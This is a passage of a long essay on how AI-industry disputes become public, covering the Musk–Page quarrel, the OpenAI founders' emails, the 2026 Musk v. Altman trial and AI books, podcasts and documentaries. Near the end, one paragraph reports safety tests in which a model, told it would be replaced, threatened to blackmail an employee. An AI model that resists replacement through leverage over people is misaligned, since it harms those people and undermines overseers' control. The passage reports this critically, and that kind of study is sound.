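But the 2015 date is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that the insult is the reason OpenAI exists. Emails from his own lawsuit, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show that Altman proposed a new AI lab to him on 25 May 2015, so that someone other than Google would develop AI first. On 24 June Altman sent a plan for its mission and governance, and Musk replied "Agree on all". The party was more than three weeks later. Musk had also been worrying about Page since before these emails. Thier cites an earlier Musk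 biography by Ashlee Vance, published that May, which describes Musk's fear that Page might naively be working towards the end of mankind. Page may have used the insult in an earlier conversation, or the quarrel may have strengthened a decision that Musk had nearly made.

Page does not seem to have given any public account of the argument. His best-known public remarks about Musk are friendly and came before the date Tegmark gives for the quarrel. In 2014, for instance, he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars to back up humanity. Futurism asked Google for comment on the Fox interview and printed no reply. Everything people know about Page's side therefore comes from Musk, from Tegmark, or from two guests whom the Times did not name.

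These sources establish that the two men argued about AI in front of guests in July 2015 and that Page used the word. There may be fewer separate sources than there appear to be, because one of the unnamed guests may have been Tegmark. They are much weaker evidence of whether Page meant the word as a serious accusation or as a tease, which listeners at a party at two in the morning could easily disagree about. Only Musk has claimed to know what the quarrel caused.

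Later accounts of the quarrel included less of Page's argument. Tegmark's book reports his belief that digital minds would turn out well if freed, and his fear of a military takeover. In Musk's television version, Page simply wants a god as soon as possible, and in Isaacson's he asks only why it would matter if machines became more intelligent than people. A reader who knew the story only from the 2023 versions would have learned that Page held a shocking opinion, but not his reasons for it.

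Some retellings also got the dates wrong. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal essay that drew on *Life 3.0*, dated the conversation to 2017, the year the book was published. In January 2024, the SSC Podcast (2024) read out a Business Insider passage with a cut in the middle. The cut made Musk's "pro-human" reply, which Isaacson places at a 2013 party, appear to come from the 2015 party.

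### The emails released in 2024

The second dispute left a written record. Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. He dropped that suit in June and filed a federal one in August. During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI feared Musk's suit was a ruse to learn about its technology through discovery, and asked the court to police his requests closely.

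OpenAI published the first emails on 5 March 2024, in a blog post by Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues (OpenAI, 2024). The quoted messages showed that Musk had wanted majority ownership and had known that the lab would not always share its research. Musk's lawyers put many more emails into the court record that November. In December OpenAI (2024) answered with a longer selection and a timeline, titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Both sides chose documents to win an argument, but because they wanted to prove opposite things, the combined record is much more useful than either selection.

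The OpenAI court records show how few people took part in the discussion of who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. In an email of 24 June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would govern it: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Where it wasn't obvious what that good required, Altman wrote, "the 5 of us would decide".

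That October, Altman suggested a "Safety Board" as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first two members. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists this exchange among the trial exhibits. By November, the plan was a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity" would need the board's consent before release.

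In the summer of 2017 the founders concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and they spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and initial control. On 13 September he proposed a board of about 12 people, or perhaps 16 if the board really did end up "deciding the fate of the world". Each member would need a deep understanding of technology, a basic understanding of AI, and "strong & sensible morals". Musk would appoint four members, giving him a quarter of the votes on a board of 16, which was the smallest share he was comfortable with. New directors would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors.

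A week later Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman with second thoughts. They said that if the project succeeded, the negotiation would prove to have been "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen". They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and warned that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator himself. They told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He left the board the following February.

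People outside this circle appear in the emails mainly as beneficiaries or an audience. In November 2015 Brockman wanted the launch announcement to appeal to researchers, while Musk preferred one aimed more at the general public because he saw value in "having the public root for us". Two weeks later Musk wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Altman's draft said that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few", less than six months after he had proposed that five people decide how to use it. The announcement OpenAI published on 11 December said instead that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

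No one in the published emails proposes asking the public or its elected representatives who should control AGI, though governments do come up. In his first message, Altman promised to comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Brockman's plan of July 2017 ended with a "Government project", followed by the note "when: ??". In January 2018 he wanted OpenAI to give governments trusted policy advice and described the moral high ground as the lab's "biggest tool". Altman came closest to managing what the public heard when he suggested, in June 2015, that they hold back a letter calling for regulation until the lab was under way.

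The founders only partly concealed their plan to share less research over time. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name the court papers black out warned Musk that giving away powerful AI could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied to the group that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk wrote back "Yup". The body of OpenAI's 2024 post left out the rest of Sutskever's sentence, which said that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk his proposed answer to a *Wired* fact-checker, which said that giving away all research might not be the best approach in the longer term. A careful reader of the press could have learned that OpenAI might become less open, but not that it was sharing research partly to recruit people.

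The emails give the non-decision theory some support. As the theory predicts, the founders discussed at length who would own and control AGI, while the public heard mostly about the danger and the good intentions. But no email shows anyone trying to keep the public out, and founders of new companies ordinarily decide board seats among themselves. Altman had also publicly called for government regulation of AI on his blog in March 2015. It seems more likely that the founders did not think to ask the public, which Bachrach and Baratz would count as a non-decision only if the founders' power was the reason nobody else raised the question.

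The record has gaps beyond the text the court blacked out. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". People who expect outsiders to read their messages some day have their frankest discussions by phone or in person, so the surviving emails probably understate how candid the founders were with one another.

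Press coverage of the emails did not always focus on governance. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* highlighted Altman's idea of funding the lab with a cryptocurrency and Musk's complaint that a deal would make OpenAI look like Microsoft's "marketing bitch". It also quoted Altman's conclusion that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. This is arguably the most important sentence in the collection, because it was the premise of the plan to build AI first.

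### The trial of April and May 2026

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026. Her order quoted private notes by Brockman, which Musk's side called a diary. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating, Brockman had written that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November he and Altman assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Afterwards, as Fortune (2026) reports, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit if they were going to do something else three months later.

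The notes are unusual evidence because Brockman wrote them for himself. They show that he was thinking about his own fortune and the fate of AGI at the same time, and that he saw a problem with the assurance, but not that money determined any decision. People write down thoughts that they later reject, and Brockman testified that the mission was his first priority. He also disclosed during the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

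The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April. Over 11 days of testimony, a jury of six women and three men heard more than 20 witnesses and saw hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk told them that artificial intelligence could kill everyone and that the way to prevent this was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. Axios noted that he avoided having to elaborate because SpaceX had recently acquired xAI and was in the quiet period that American securities rules impose before a company sells shares to the public.

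Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person could be allowed to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". This fits the 2017 emails in which Brockman and Sutskever made the same point to Musk. His statement omits that the alternative he proposed in 2015 was control by five people.

Other testimony also portrayed the debate over AI risk as an argument among insiders. Musk said he had warned President Obama about the dangers of AI in a private meeting in 2015, according to VCPost's *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he compared superintelligent AI to a very smart child whose parents can't control it once it grows up but can instil values such as honesty. Jurors also heard that Musk called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" when the researcher cautioned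 him at a staff meeting that racing towards AGI could be unsafe.

The judge did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert, but she barred him from using the word "extinction", which she thought would prejudice the jury. Musk had already told the jury, while describing his own motives, that AI could kill everyone. The restriction was a normal use of her power, since the legal question was whether OpenAI had broken a promise to a donor. As a result, the most closely watched proceeding about the founders' dispute could not examine whether the danger they had cited was real.

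### What came out about Altman's removal

OpenAI's board had fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Brockman, whom they removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Investors pressed the directors to reinstate Altman, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Within five days he was back as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their seats.

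The board's removal of Sam Altman, the subject of a feature film, made OpenAI's internal disputes front-page news, but the directors gave the public almost no explanation. Metz and colleagues wrote that the directors no longer trusted Altman to build AI that would benefit humanity. IBTimes UK repeated a more dramatic report that the board had acted to stop him from releasing a model called Q*, which supposedly threatened humanity. Emmett Shear, whom the directors appointed as a temporary replacement, denied at the time that any specific disagreement over safety was the reason.

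The lawsuit produced a fuller account under oath. In a deposition made public in late 2025, Sutskever said he had written a memo of about 50 pages for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. At the trial, several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Toner had said much the same on a podcast in 2024. The testimony therefore mainly confirmed what attentive listeners already knew, but this time the witnesses were cross-examined, and reporters from around the world were present.

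On this evidence, the board seems to have fired Altman because directors thought they could not rely on what he told them, rather than because of Q*. Their distrust bears on existential risk, since a board can't supervise a dangerous technology if the chief executive misleads it, but it is very different from panic over a particular machine. The directors who testified had an interest in defending a decision that cost them their seats, Altman's side had an equally strong interest in making it look petty, and the jury did not have to decide between their accounts.

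### The verdict and the people outside

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year limit on his claims had expired. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, as Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its mission failed as well.

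The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a charity. Musk called the ruling a technicality and said he would appeal. An appeal may be difficult because the timing is a question of fact. The judge said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that OpenAI had won but that the worst documents about its governance were now permanently on the public record.

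Demonstrators against both men regularly gathered outside the courthouse. On their signs, they argued that the real losers were ordinary people, whose lives were being upended by an industry controlled by out-of-touch billionaires who couldn't get along. Inside, the nine jurors were the only members of the public with a formal role, and the questions on their verdict form concerned deadlines and donations, not who should control AGI. Even if Musk had won everything he asked for, OpenAI would have had a different board and its charitable arm would have received a great deal of money, but the demonstrators would have had no more say than before.

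Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar complaint in more measured terms. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the trial was a reminder of how much the future of AI depends on the personal rivalries of "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures". Newspapers covered the demonstrators because two of those figures were fighting in court, much as Bennett's indexing theory would predict, although the coverage was more sympathetic than he would have expected. The demonstrators shared attention with less serious material, such as texts between Altman and a former OpenAI executive that became memes and the subject of parody songs.

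### Which disputes become public

Cases like these can prove who discussed what, and when. An email from June 2015 is better evidence of what Altman wanted then than anything he has said since. It can also correct a story that a participant has told for years, as it does with Musk's account of why OpenAI exists. But these cases are poor evidence of how technology leaders generally behave, because the disputes that become public are not a random sample.

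These disputes usually became public because someone had a reason to disclose them. Musk began telling the Page story on television while he was starting a rival to OpenAI, and OpenAI published his emails within a week of his suing. The rest, such as Brockman's notes, came out because a court could compel people who would rather have kept quiet. If everyone prefers silence and nobody sues, a dispute will leave little public record. This biases the record towards quarrels between rivals and towards whatever is legally relevant. Musk's claims concerned a charity, so the court papers contain much more detail about shares and board seats than about how anyone planned to keep AGI under control.

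Other disputes from the same years are known only in outline. Metz and colleagues reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that Dario Amodei and several others at OpenAI asked its board to remove Altman before they left to found Anthropic. If true, this was a first attempt at what the board did in 2023, and it may have mattered as much as the fight with Musk, but no court has published those emails. Even less is known about DeepMind's ethics board, which first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room at SpaceX, less than a month after the party, with Musk and Page both present. The public learned of the meeting eight years later from three anonymous sources, and no record of what the members said has been published.

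Chance played a part even in the OpenAI case. Most lawsuits settle, and Goldman quotes a colleague at *Fortune*, Jeremy Kahn, who had expected Musk to settle at the last minute. If he had settled, the public would still have had the emails and the passages from Brockman's notes that the judge had quoted in January, but would not have heard Toner and McCauley testify in open court about why they fired Altman.

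## Books and podcasts as the record of AI history

Few people have read the emails from Musk's lawsuit. Most who know about them heard of them from an author or a podcast host, who had to choose a few events from more than a decade.

That choice depends partly on who will talk. When Adam Becker was researching *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about the futures that technology billionaires promise, their companies' chief executives stonewalled him, according to StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*. He instead checked published predictions with experts. An author can judge public promises well this way, but can't find out what the executives told one another in private. Documents can reveal some of those private exchanges, which is why the lawsuit was so useful to writers.

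Authors also need scenes. Two famous men arguing about Mars provide a setting and a last word, while a company's gradual decision to hire cheap labour abroad is much harder to dramatise. Authors also read each other's books, and reusing a published anecdote takes less effort than reporting a new one. It also feels safer because somebody else has presumably checked it.

### Four books and their sources

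Two histories of OpenAI came out on 20 May 2025. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Sam Altman, with his cooperation, and Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* without it. Cadwalladr (2026) recounts in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* that Hao had spent time inside OpenAI years earlier, when few reporters had any access, and was worried by what she saw. Hao says the company promised for months to cooperate with her book and never did. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the coming books about it, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. Without naming Hao, he added that some people were "intent on twisting things".

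Altman's refusal to help Hao probably limited her book less than one might expect. She drew on 300 interviews with around 260 people, as well as correspondence and documents, according to Hendrix's *Decolonizing the Future*. Hagey conducted more than 250 interviews, some of them with Altman and his family. The *Empire of AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes the two authors' sources as similar and Hao's book as broader and more critical. Altman's help gave Hagey more about his childhood and early career, but both authors could reconstruct his 2023 firing from the accounts of other people who were there.

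The two authors differed more in what they thought the story was. "I didn't want to write a corporate book," Hao told an interviewer, in a conversation transcribed by Cockatoo. She thought the companies' claim to benefit everyone did not hold in places unlike Silicon Valley, so she visited some of them. Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI* (2026) highlights her reporting on the exploitation of workers in Kenya and on attempts to take huge amounts of fresh water from communities in Chile. The Kenyan workers read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of its products.

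The Chilean chapter also contained the book's best-known mistake, an overestimate of how much water a data centre there would use. Hao acknowledged the error in November 2025, after the writer Andy Masley and others had checked her figures. Several reporters with rival sources have covered Altman's firing, so a mistake about it is likely to come out quickly. Far fewer people could check the Chilean figure, which went uncorrected for six months.

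*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, is an argument rather than a history, and they needed nobody's cooperation to write it. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They reason from how engineers train AI models, draw on parables and past engineering disasters, and devote the middle of the book to a fictional AI, Sable, that kills everyone. Readers learn why some people expect extinction, which most histories cover in a few sentences, but much less about who made which decisions at AI companies. Yudkowsky could have told some of that history from memory. In 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, and Altman has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

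Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist, had the most cooperative subject. Demis Hassabis gave him many hours of interviews for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which follows Hassabis from his childhood as a chess prodigy through the sale of DeepMind to Google and on to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize. OpenAI's founders had discussed Hassabis in their emails as a possible dictator, so he had good reason to want his own version in print, though that doesn't make Mallaby's account wrong. For years, most readers had known Hassabis mainly as the man Musk feared, and Mallaby was at least able to ask him about that directly.

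### *The Last Invention*

Longview, an independent American outlet, released the first two episodes of its podcast *The Last Invention* on 2 October 2025. Gregory Warner, who made his name at NPR, and Andy Mills, a veteran podcast producer, tell much of the story as a conversation in which Mills explains what he has found and Warner asks questions.

The hosts begin with a tip from Mike Brock, a former technology executive who alleged a conspiracy in Silicon Valley to replace much of the American government with AI. They use it mainly to introduce "a much bigger story", the race to build AGI within a few years. The conspiracy is a good hook but slightly misleading, because the companies in that race announce their goal openly. Listeners who were surprised by the goal had mostly been busy with other things rather than deceived, as Downs would have expected.

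The second episode starts with Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines might one day take control. The next three cover AI's victories at games, the race that led to ChatGPT, and the months after its release, when Hinton and Bengio became frightened of what they had helped to create. The hosts then devote one episode each to people who want to stop superintelligence ("doomers"), people who want to proceed carefully and cooperatively ("scouts"), and people who think faster progress is a moral duty ("accelerationists").

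Longview credits 23 guests across these eight episodes, and none ran a frontier lab. Hagey and Bengio each appear in four episodes, while Hao and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, each appear in three. Much of what listeners hear about the labs therefore comes from other journalists.

The hosts interviewed people outside this argument mostly after the main story ended. They spoke to Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist, about what government should do, and to Steve Bannon, the right-wing populist, who complained that the public was underwriting secretive labs while losing jobs and eventually its autonomy. In February 2026 they devoted an episode to sceptics, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is powerful but will spread slowly, like other technologies. Listeners who stopped after the eighth episode would have heard three camps that disagree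 about what to do but mostly agree that something enormous is coming.

In April 2026 the podcast itself became a historical source. Prosecutors had just charged Daniel Moreno-Gama with trying to kill Altman. Several months before the attack, Longview's team had contacted him on the chat service Discord, where he posted under a pseudonym. He mentioned to a producer the idea of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. He agreed to an interview and described how he came to believe that humanity would survive only if AGI was stopped. Longview published the interview on 16 April, soon after his arrest.

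### How "Speedrun" reused earlier works

The fourth episode, "Speedrun", covers the race to ChatGPT. Its sources are unusually easy to trace because its published notes link to Hao's and Hagey's books, an interview President Obama gave to *Wired*, Thiel's conversation with the columnist Ross Douthat, Musk's first appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, Roose's podcast *Hard Fork* and a documentary about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. StationLM's *EP 4* (2025), a transcript of the episode, shows how the hosts used these sources.

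The episode's central anecdote is a meeting between Musk and Hassabis in 2012, which had already passed through several hands:

1. Maureen Dowd told the story in *Vanity Fair* in 2017. Musk called colonising other planets the most important project in the world, and Hassabis replied that his own work on superintelligence was. When Musk suggested Mars as a refuge from dangerous AI, Hassabis, amused, said that AI would simply follow people there.
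2. In his 2023 biography, Isaacson had Musk fall silent for almost a minute as he took in the danger, then invest in DeepMind to keep an eye on it.
3. Thiel, who says he helped broker the meeting, told it to Douthat in June 2025. In his version Hassabis speaks first, and Musk goes quiet at the end.
4. Mills played Thiel's version that October, and Hao described what Musk was thinking: "who is this guy?"

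A joke had become a threat as the story was retold. Mills calls it a Silicon Valley "folk tale" and says he heard it from dozens of people. Very few of them can have been in the room, so their number shows how popular the story is, not how accurate.

The hosts took their account of the founders' fight over OpenAI from Hagey and the court emails, but changed the order of events. In the episode, AlphaGo's victory in 2016 alarms Musk, who warns that OpenAI is on "a path of certain failure". The founders then discuss a for-profit company, and Sutskever warns Musk against becoming a dictator. Musk actually wrote the line about failure in January 2018, four months after Sutskever's warning. The new order makes a neater story, in which the founders break up because Musk panics over a rival's victory.

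Most of the AlphaGo scene depends on recordings of the match, including audio from the documentary. Listeners hear commentators puzzle over the program's strange 37th move and then hear Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, resign. The hosts do not mention that Lee won the fourth of the five games.

They took from Rogan's 2018 interview Musk's complaint that he had warned everyone and "nobody listens". Mills admits he had not noticed this part until he went back to the recording, because the news coverage was about Musk smoking marijuana on camera.

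The hosts relied on Roose and another writer, Jasmine Sun, for their account of Amodei's departure from OpenAI in 2020, since Amodei had not accepted an interview. Roose and Sun were working on a book in which he is a central character, and Roose said he was saving some "juicier stories" for it. The hosts conclude that nobody knows what Amodei saw that scared him. Yet the *New York Times* had already reported that he tried to have the board remove Altman, which is at least part of an answer.

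The hosts also leave out significant parts of Hao's account. They joke about OpenAI's engineers pouring Wikipedia and copyrighted books into their model, and they report the lawsuits that followed, but they never mention the Kenyan workers. In telling how OpenAI began, they also omit Larry Page and his quarrel with Musk, which Musk calls the reason OpenAI exists.

Others have since drawn on the episode. Mills discussed the series on another podcast, and the topics listed in The Fifth Column's *Destroy All Robots…Before They Destroy US* include "When Elon warned Obama". Software has also introduced errors. One speaker in "Speedrun" says that the people who warned about AI started the race to build it, but StationLM's transcript has "weren't about it" instead of "warned about it", so the speaker's point is lost.

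### Leaders who tell their own story

Long interviews let technology leaders reach an audience without an author in between. Musk told Tucker Carlson about Page in 2023, and later that year he made his fourth appearance with Lex Fridman, a podcaster whose conversations often last for hours (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*). The format also leaves room for technical questions that few newspaper reporters would have space for. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Fridman opens by asking about a conjecture from Hassabis's Nobel lecture, that classical learning algorithms can efficiently model any pattern found in nature.

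Podcast interviews are good evidence of what leaders want people to believe, and sometimes of how they reason, but much weaker evidence of what happened, because the host seldom has documents to hand or wants a confrontation. About six months before his case against OpenAI came to trial, Musk discussed it on a friendly podcast for almost nine minutes, under a heading that mentioned "OpenAI's great irony", according to the topic list in Speak AI's *Elon Musk*. In court, OpenAI's lawyers could ask him about his own for-profit AI company.

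One advantage of long interviews is that people who talk for hours, several times a year, eventually contradict themselves. Musk told Fridman that the key moment in the end of his friendship with Page was Sutskever's hiring, which fits poorly with his later emphasis on an insult.

### Familiar and neglected episodes

Several works repeat the same few episodes:

- Musk's meeting with Hassabis (Dowd, Isaacson, Hao and *The Last Invention*)
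- the dinners in 2015 that led to OpenAI (Hao, Hagey and *The Last Invention*)
- AlphaGo's defeat of Lee (the documentary, Mallaby and *The Last Invention*)
- the founders' struggle for control in 2017 (Hao, Hagey and *The Last Invention*)
- Altman's firing and return (Hao and Hagey, among many others)

Popular histories seldom cover other episodes. Hao is unusual in writing about data workers at length. Kunihiko Fukushima built an important forerunner of modern image-recognition networks in Japan around 1980, but few general readers know his name. Amodei was working at Baidu, a Chinese company, when he first studied how models improve with size, and "Speedrun" covers this in a sentence. None of the 23 guests in the main season of *The Last Invention* came from a Chinese lab, although DeepSeek had shaken American stock markets with a cheap and capable model only eight months before the podcast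 began.

Books and podcasts give a history of AI in which a few men in California and London seem to have done nearly everything. The main reason may be access rather than bias. American reporters can telephone people in San Francisco, read court papers in English and play recordings that their listeners will understand. By contrast, DeepSeek's founder rarely gives interviews, and no lawsuit has made his emails public.

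### Drama as a way in

"Speedrun" uses a feud to hold the attention of listeners who might not otherwise spend an hour on machine learning. It also explains how AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, why engineers cannot fully explain what such a system does, and why Amodei thinks safety researchers need powerful models to study. He compares working without them to learning about Formula One safety on an old Honda Civic. EnterpriseAM's *Will AI be humanity's last invention?* praises the hosts for making the apocalypse sound entertaining. Podcast Review's *The Last Invention Concludes with Blind Optimism on AI* credits the historical episodes with improving listeners' understanding of AI but criticizes the later, more speculative ones as vague.

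Personal stories can also be accurate explanations. If a few people made the important decisions, their fears and grudges helped cause what happened. C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes Hao, who does not flatter founders, describing the technology as the product of "thousands of subjective choices" by people with the power to make them.

A focus on rivalry can crowd out the public side of the story, as it does in the opening of the podcast episode "Speedrun". In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened civilisation and needed regulation. In the episode, an uncomfortable silence follows, a governor asks about Tesla's Model 3, and the politicians "never return to the subject". But the episode leaves out a further exchange that reporters at the meeting described. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona,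 told Musk that he still did not understand what kind of rules policymakers were supposed to write, and Musk answered that the government should first learn as much as possible.

This seems a stronger objection to which dramas get told than to the use of drama. A Kenyan worker who spends his days reading about abuse also has a personal story, and Hao told such stories in a book that sold well. But Penguin Random House advertises the book with Altman's "sudden firing and triumphant return" before mentioning her reporting from the rest of the world.

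### Audiences and learning

*Empire of AI* became a bestseller, and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the top ten of the *New York Times* list for hardcover nonfiction. These placings measure sales rather than readership, since many people don't finish the books they buy.

About a month after its launch, *The Last Invention* ranked second among technology podcasts and 185th among all podcasts on Apple's US charts, according to Rephonic's *The Last Invention*. It was a hit in its category but far from a national event. Chart positions don't show how many people listened. Longview's page on Castbox, a smaller app, lists 19,762 plays for 11 episodes, or about 1,800 each, but most of the audience presumably listened elsewhere. Podnews' *The Last Invention* lists an average of 4.8 from 1,757 ratings, which come from people who cared enough to leave one.

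These figures do not measure whether anyone learned anything. To find out, researchers would have to test what people know before and after listening and compare them with similar people who had not listened. The Castbox page has two comments, both from the same listener. In one, the listener objects to comparing AI to the car industry and proposes human genetic engineering instead, where countries including China have used laws to slow a dangerous technology.

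## Documentaries and feature films

Unlike a podcast, a feature film may cost tens of millions of dollars, and its makers usually need another company to get it into cinemas. The expense may be worthwhile for anyone who wants the public to know about disputes over AI, because a drama with famous actors could inform people who would never read a book about OpenAI.

### What decides how many people see a film

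Documentaries and feature films both need funding. Documentary makers also need access to the people they cover, since a film about AI executives is much harder to sell if no executive appears in it. Dramatists can manage without access because American law generally lets them portray public figures without permission. Both then need a distributor, a company that buys the right to release the film, pays for advertising and persuades cinemas to show it. The distributor chooses the release date and the number of cinemas, and often decides how soon people can watch at home.

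Even successful documentaries have small cinema audiences. *You Can See Everything* took $15 million in its first weekend in October 2026, the biggest documentary opening in 13 years (Fuster, 2026, *'You Can See Everything' Earns Largest Doc Opening in 13 Years*). At about $12 a ticket, that is 1.25 million people, or less than 0.4% of Americans. Its distributor, A24, had help that a film about AI policy would lack. *How 'You Can See Everything' Shattered Box Office Records* (Chitwood, 2026) credits the comedian Nathan Fielder's fans, a mysterious marketing campaign and viewers' fear of spoilers. Documentaries could be independent hits in the early 2000s, but The A.V. Club's *You Can See Everything is making box office history* (2026) describes a much harder market since the 2010s.

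### *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Roher had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, a film about the Russian opposition leader, and two of the producers, Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, had won Oscars for *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Focus Features, the distributor, mentions both earlier films on its page for the documentary before it mentions AI. The documentary premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026, and Focus released it in American cinemas on 27 March.

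Roher had just finished *Navalny* when the producers approached him about *The AI Doc*, and he refused until they persuaded him that the subject was too important to turn down. Silverstein (2026) reports in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that the team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people and that Roher then interviewed more than 40 experts, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, declined to take part. Silverstein, writing for the Sundance festival, says Musk declined too, but Tallerico (2026) says in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* that Musk agreed to take part and never turned up.

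Roher builds the film around his wife's first pregnancy and asks people who disagree completely whether this is a good or a bad time to have a child. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, says he has friends working on AI risk who think that "their kids won't see high school". Another interviewee suggests that a superhuman AI might regard humans the way humans regard ants, which people mostly leave alone but kill in huge numbers when they need the land for a road. The optimists promise every child a personal tutor and every home a medical expert, and one tells Roher that there has never been a better time to have a child. Between the interviews, Roher and Tyrell use animations to explain difficult ideas and to illustrate Roher's own "anxiety mountain".

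They also cover harms that have already happened, including suicides linked to ChatGPT, fake nude images of real people and environmental damage from data centres. Tallerico thought they gave the suicides and fake images too little time.

Silverstein mentions an AI that learned to blackmail a chief executive because it feared being replaced. This probably refers to tests that Anthropic published in 2025, in which researchers invented a company, told a model it would be replaced, and gave it compromising information about an employee. The model often threatened to use the information, which is worrying. But no real person was blackmailed, and "feared" is an interpretation of what the model did. Someone who knew only the one-sentence version could easily think this happened at a real company.

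Altman's line to Roher, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March," got the strongest reaction at the premiere, where Silverstein heard something between a laugh and a gasp from the audience. Altman's first child was born in February 2025, somewhat early, so he probably gave the interview more than a year before the film reached cinemas. Roher could not have asked him about Sutskever's deposition or the testimony at the trial, which came out later.

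Silverstein and Tallerico both liked the film. Silverstein called it funny, overwhelming and intimate, but was writing for a festival that had reason to praise a film it chose to show. Tallerico, a more independent reviewer, praised Roher's curiosity and thought the film's greatest strength was its attempt to start a conversation rather than settle one. His main complaint was that Roher let the optimists describe their future "without enough interrogation regarding class and wealth". He wrote that Musk's children may well get digital tutors and doctors, but that life-changing technology has never been available to everyone.

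This is one version of a broader objection that Roher got remarkable access to powerful people and did little with it. Silverstein, who admired the film, observed that the directors "don't referee these contradictions so much as sit inside them". Viewers who hear one expert predict extinction and another predict paradise learn that experts disagree, but get little help deciding who is right. They can learn something about Altman's state of mind from his answer about fatherhood, but they can't use it to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

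The objection is fair, but difficult to meet in a 104-minute film. Even without animation or scenes of Roher's family, more than 40 people sharing the time equally would get about two and a half minutes each. Unlike a court, a documentary maker can't compel anyone to answer, and one known for hostile interviews may not get another chief executive to agree to one. Roher could still have interviewed fewer people and pressed them harder, but the film would have been narrower.

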